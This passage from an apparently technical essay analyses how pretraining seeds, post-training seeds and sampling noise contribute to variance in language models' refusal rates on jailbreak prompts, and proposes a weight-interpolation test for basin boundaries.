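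This last kind of noise is easy to reduce. One answer to each of 440 requests gives a compliance rate with a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points, while 20 answers to each of 3,000 requests bring that down to about 0.2. Reducing P takes more post-training runs, and reducing R takes more pretraining runs.

### What three seeds can establish

Lu and colleagues' main result is large compared with the noise they measured. Safety text at the end of pretraining protected 8.2 points of refusal, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. They calculated the difference between the branches separately for each seed, so 0.9 is the standard deviation of that difference, and the standard error is 0.9/√3, or about 0.5. Because a standard deviation estimated from three values is unreliable, a 95% interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of the usual two. It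 runs from about 6 to 10 points, well above zero.

For branches that split off later, at 504 billion tokens, the protection was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. Lu and colleagues used three seeds in most of their experiments. If they did so here, the standard error is 2.6 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 14. The interval includes both zero and the 9.1 points they measured in the same way at 49 billion tokens, so this comparison can't establish that the protection fades. The models at 4 trillion tokens are better evidence that it does, because the safety-text branch finished no more than 0.2 points ahead on any of the three lists of requests, and 4 points behind on one.

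The seeds did not change the final window of pretraining, so the three finished models of each branch all descend from one checkpoint. Post-training that checkpoint many more times would measure its behaviour very precisely, but would not show how a second pass through the safety text might have turned out. The small standard error is therefore evidence that these two checkpoints respond differently to DPO, but not that the safety text is the reason. The repeat on Pythia provides some evidence for that, because it uses a second pair of starting checkpoints and finds a difference in the same direction.

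### How much a new pretraining seed changes a base model

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares models fine-tuned from several BERT checkpoints that differed in their pretraining seed. It uses an F statistic, the variance between pretraining seeds divided by the variance within them, which would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. On a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to, models with the same pretraining seed relied on gender stereotypes to a similar degree. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides 25 BERT checkpoints with different seeds and a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, that includes the choice of pretraining seed in the uncertainty of a result.

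For models that generate text, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models each use four options equally often, this kappa means they choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

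Two of the ten largest models were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and they ended up less accurate than the rest. A random pick of three of those ten runs has a 53% chance of including at least one outlier. A standard deviation from three pretraining runs can therefore be far too small or mostly reflect a single run that went wrong.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed five of the seeds at each size through training. It compared the probabilities p and q that two models gave to each possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, which is zero when the models agree exactly. The models barely changed for the first 16 steps or so. They became much more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is, and then moved sharply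 apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting closer to the true pattern of the text even while they moved apart. Two walkers can do the same if they start together 10 kilometres south of a town and one ends up 3 kilometres east of it and the other 3 kilometres west.

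Models trained with different seeds differed most on rare words, where they finished further apart than they began. If harmful requests are similarly rare in pretraining text, checkpoints might differ more in handling them than average loss suggests. But neither study tested safety or post-trained its models.

### Refusal across repeated pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured all four terms for refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took models with a billion weights from DataDecide, a public collection, where the models had been pretrained on 25 data recipes (different selections of text) with three seeds per recipe. They gave every checkpoint the same SFT and DPO with two post-training seeds, which made 150 finished models, and tested each model 20 times on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

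The share of prompts that a model failed to refuse had a standard deviation of 3.5 points due to the recipe, 2.7 due to the pretraining run, 2.1 due to the post-training seed and 0.15 due to sampling. Squaring these gives

V = 12.3 + 7.3 + 4.4 + 0.02,

or about 24. The checkpoint, which combines recipe and run, thus accounts for about four fifths of the variance that remains after identical post-training. The whole spread is modest, though, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

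The exact split of the variance is uncertain. Chang and colleagues don't claim that the pretraining run matters more than the post-training seed, because the interval for the difference between the two variances includes zero. When they used another model to judge the answers, the recipe became the smallest of the three main terms. The original judge also missed many refusals, an error that extra sampling would not correct. An audit of its labels lowered the average non-refusal rate from 53% to 28%.

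With n pretraining runs and k post-training seeds for each, the squared standard error of a recipe's average is

R/n + P/(nk),

where P now includes the tiny sampling term. Raising k shrinks only the second part.

| Pretraining runs | Post-training seeds per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 |

By this formula, 12 pretraining runs with one post-training seed each would bring the error down to one point. With fewer than eight pretraining runs, no number of post-training seeds would be enough. Extra post-training seeds are still worth having, because a post-training run took Chang and colleagues about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 745 for a pretraining run. With those figures, using four post-training seeds per pretraining run instead of one gives the same precision with fewer pretraining runs and about 20% less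 computing.

These figures give a rough estimate of chance variation in experiments with one model per condition. By chance alone, the difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained on positive documents finished 29 points better than the baseline with the "AI assistant" prompt, nearly six times that amount. The model trained on negative documents oddly also finished 14 points better than the baseline. That is just under three times the standard deviation, so chance is a more plausible explanation for this result than for the 29-point difference. Tice and colleagues used larger models and a different test, so their results may vary more or less. Lu and colleagues' branches share all but the last 1% of their pretraining, so 4.9 points is probably an overestimate for them.

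Averages also hide much of what a pretraining run determines. Chang and colleagues correlated the models' refusals prompt by prompt and corrected for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.984 between two post-trained copies of one checkpoint, 0.811 between copies of two checkpoints that differed only in their pretraining seed, and 0.779 between copies of checkpoints with different recipes. So two models can refuse equally often but refuse noticeably different requests, and most of that difference appears when the pretraining run changes, even if the text stays the same.

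Pretraining a model again with the same seed does not produce the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, starting weights and data order. Rounding differences in the hardware made these runs diverge from the first step onward. The final weights were about 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds, and the correlation between the models' refusals was only 0.844.

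Changing the post-training data can still affect refusals more than changing the checkpoint does. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT with examples from other public sources, the correlation between a checkpoint's old and new refusals fell to 0.558, well below the 0.811 for two different pretraining runs with the same safety examples. This comparison used one data recipe and three checkpoints.

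### A test for a basin boundary

Variances measure how widely outcomes spread, but they can't show whether a boundary runs between them. To look for one, an experimenter could take two checkpoints, A and B, that lead to different outcomes under the same post-training, and fill in the space between them:

1. Check that the loss barrier between A and B is close to zero.
2. Mix their weights in several proportions, for example in steps of 10%.
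3. Post-train every mixture identically, with several seeds.
4. Plot the outcome against the share of B, then repeat with longer post-training.

The toy systems from earlier show what to look for. A starts at −0.3 and B at 0.5. These numbers are values of x in the double well and differences between the two weights in the flat valley. In the last row, the penalty on large weights has a strength of 0.5.

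| | All A | 25% B | 50% B | 75% B | All B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Double well, after 1 unit of time | −0.65 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Double well, after 5 units | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flat valley, at any time | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Flat valley with penalty, after 5 units | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

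Longer training turns the slope into a jump if there is a boundary; otherwise the slope stays the same or fades. The double well still looks fairly smooth after one unit of time, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with longer post-training.

The experimenter should also record the probability of refusal, since pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual change look like a jump. Averaging over seeds can make a jump look gradual. If six runs from a mixture near the boundary finish with a refusal rate of 90% and four finish with 20%, the average is 62%, although no run came near that rate. The experimenter should therefore plot each run separately. A smooth result would apply only to the line between A and B, since a boundary could lie in another direction.

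The first step rules out many pairs of checkpoints. In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022), mixtures of two separately pretrained models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-C4, failed at basic language tasks. Post-training such a mixture would mostly test how well a damaged model recovers. Chang and colleagues' runs are unsuitable for the same reason, at least without first matching up their neurons, because the weights of two runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.0004. Lu and colleagues' web-text and safety-text branches are more promising because they share their first 49 billion tokens.

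The test may be untried, as a brief search of preprints turned up no study that post-trains mixtures of two starting checkpoints. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* comes closest. It measured the loss at every tenth of the way between two fine-tuned BERT models but did not train the mixtures further. The test would take a manageable amount of compute. Eleven starting points with three seeds each make 33 post-training runs. For a model with a billion weights, these would take about 1,000 GPU-hours at Chang and colleagues' rate, a third more than a single pretraining run.
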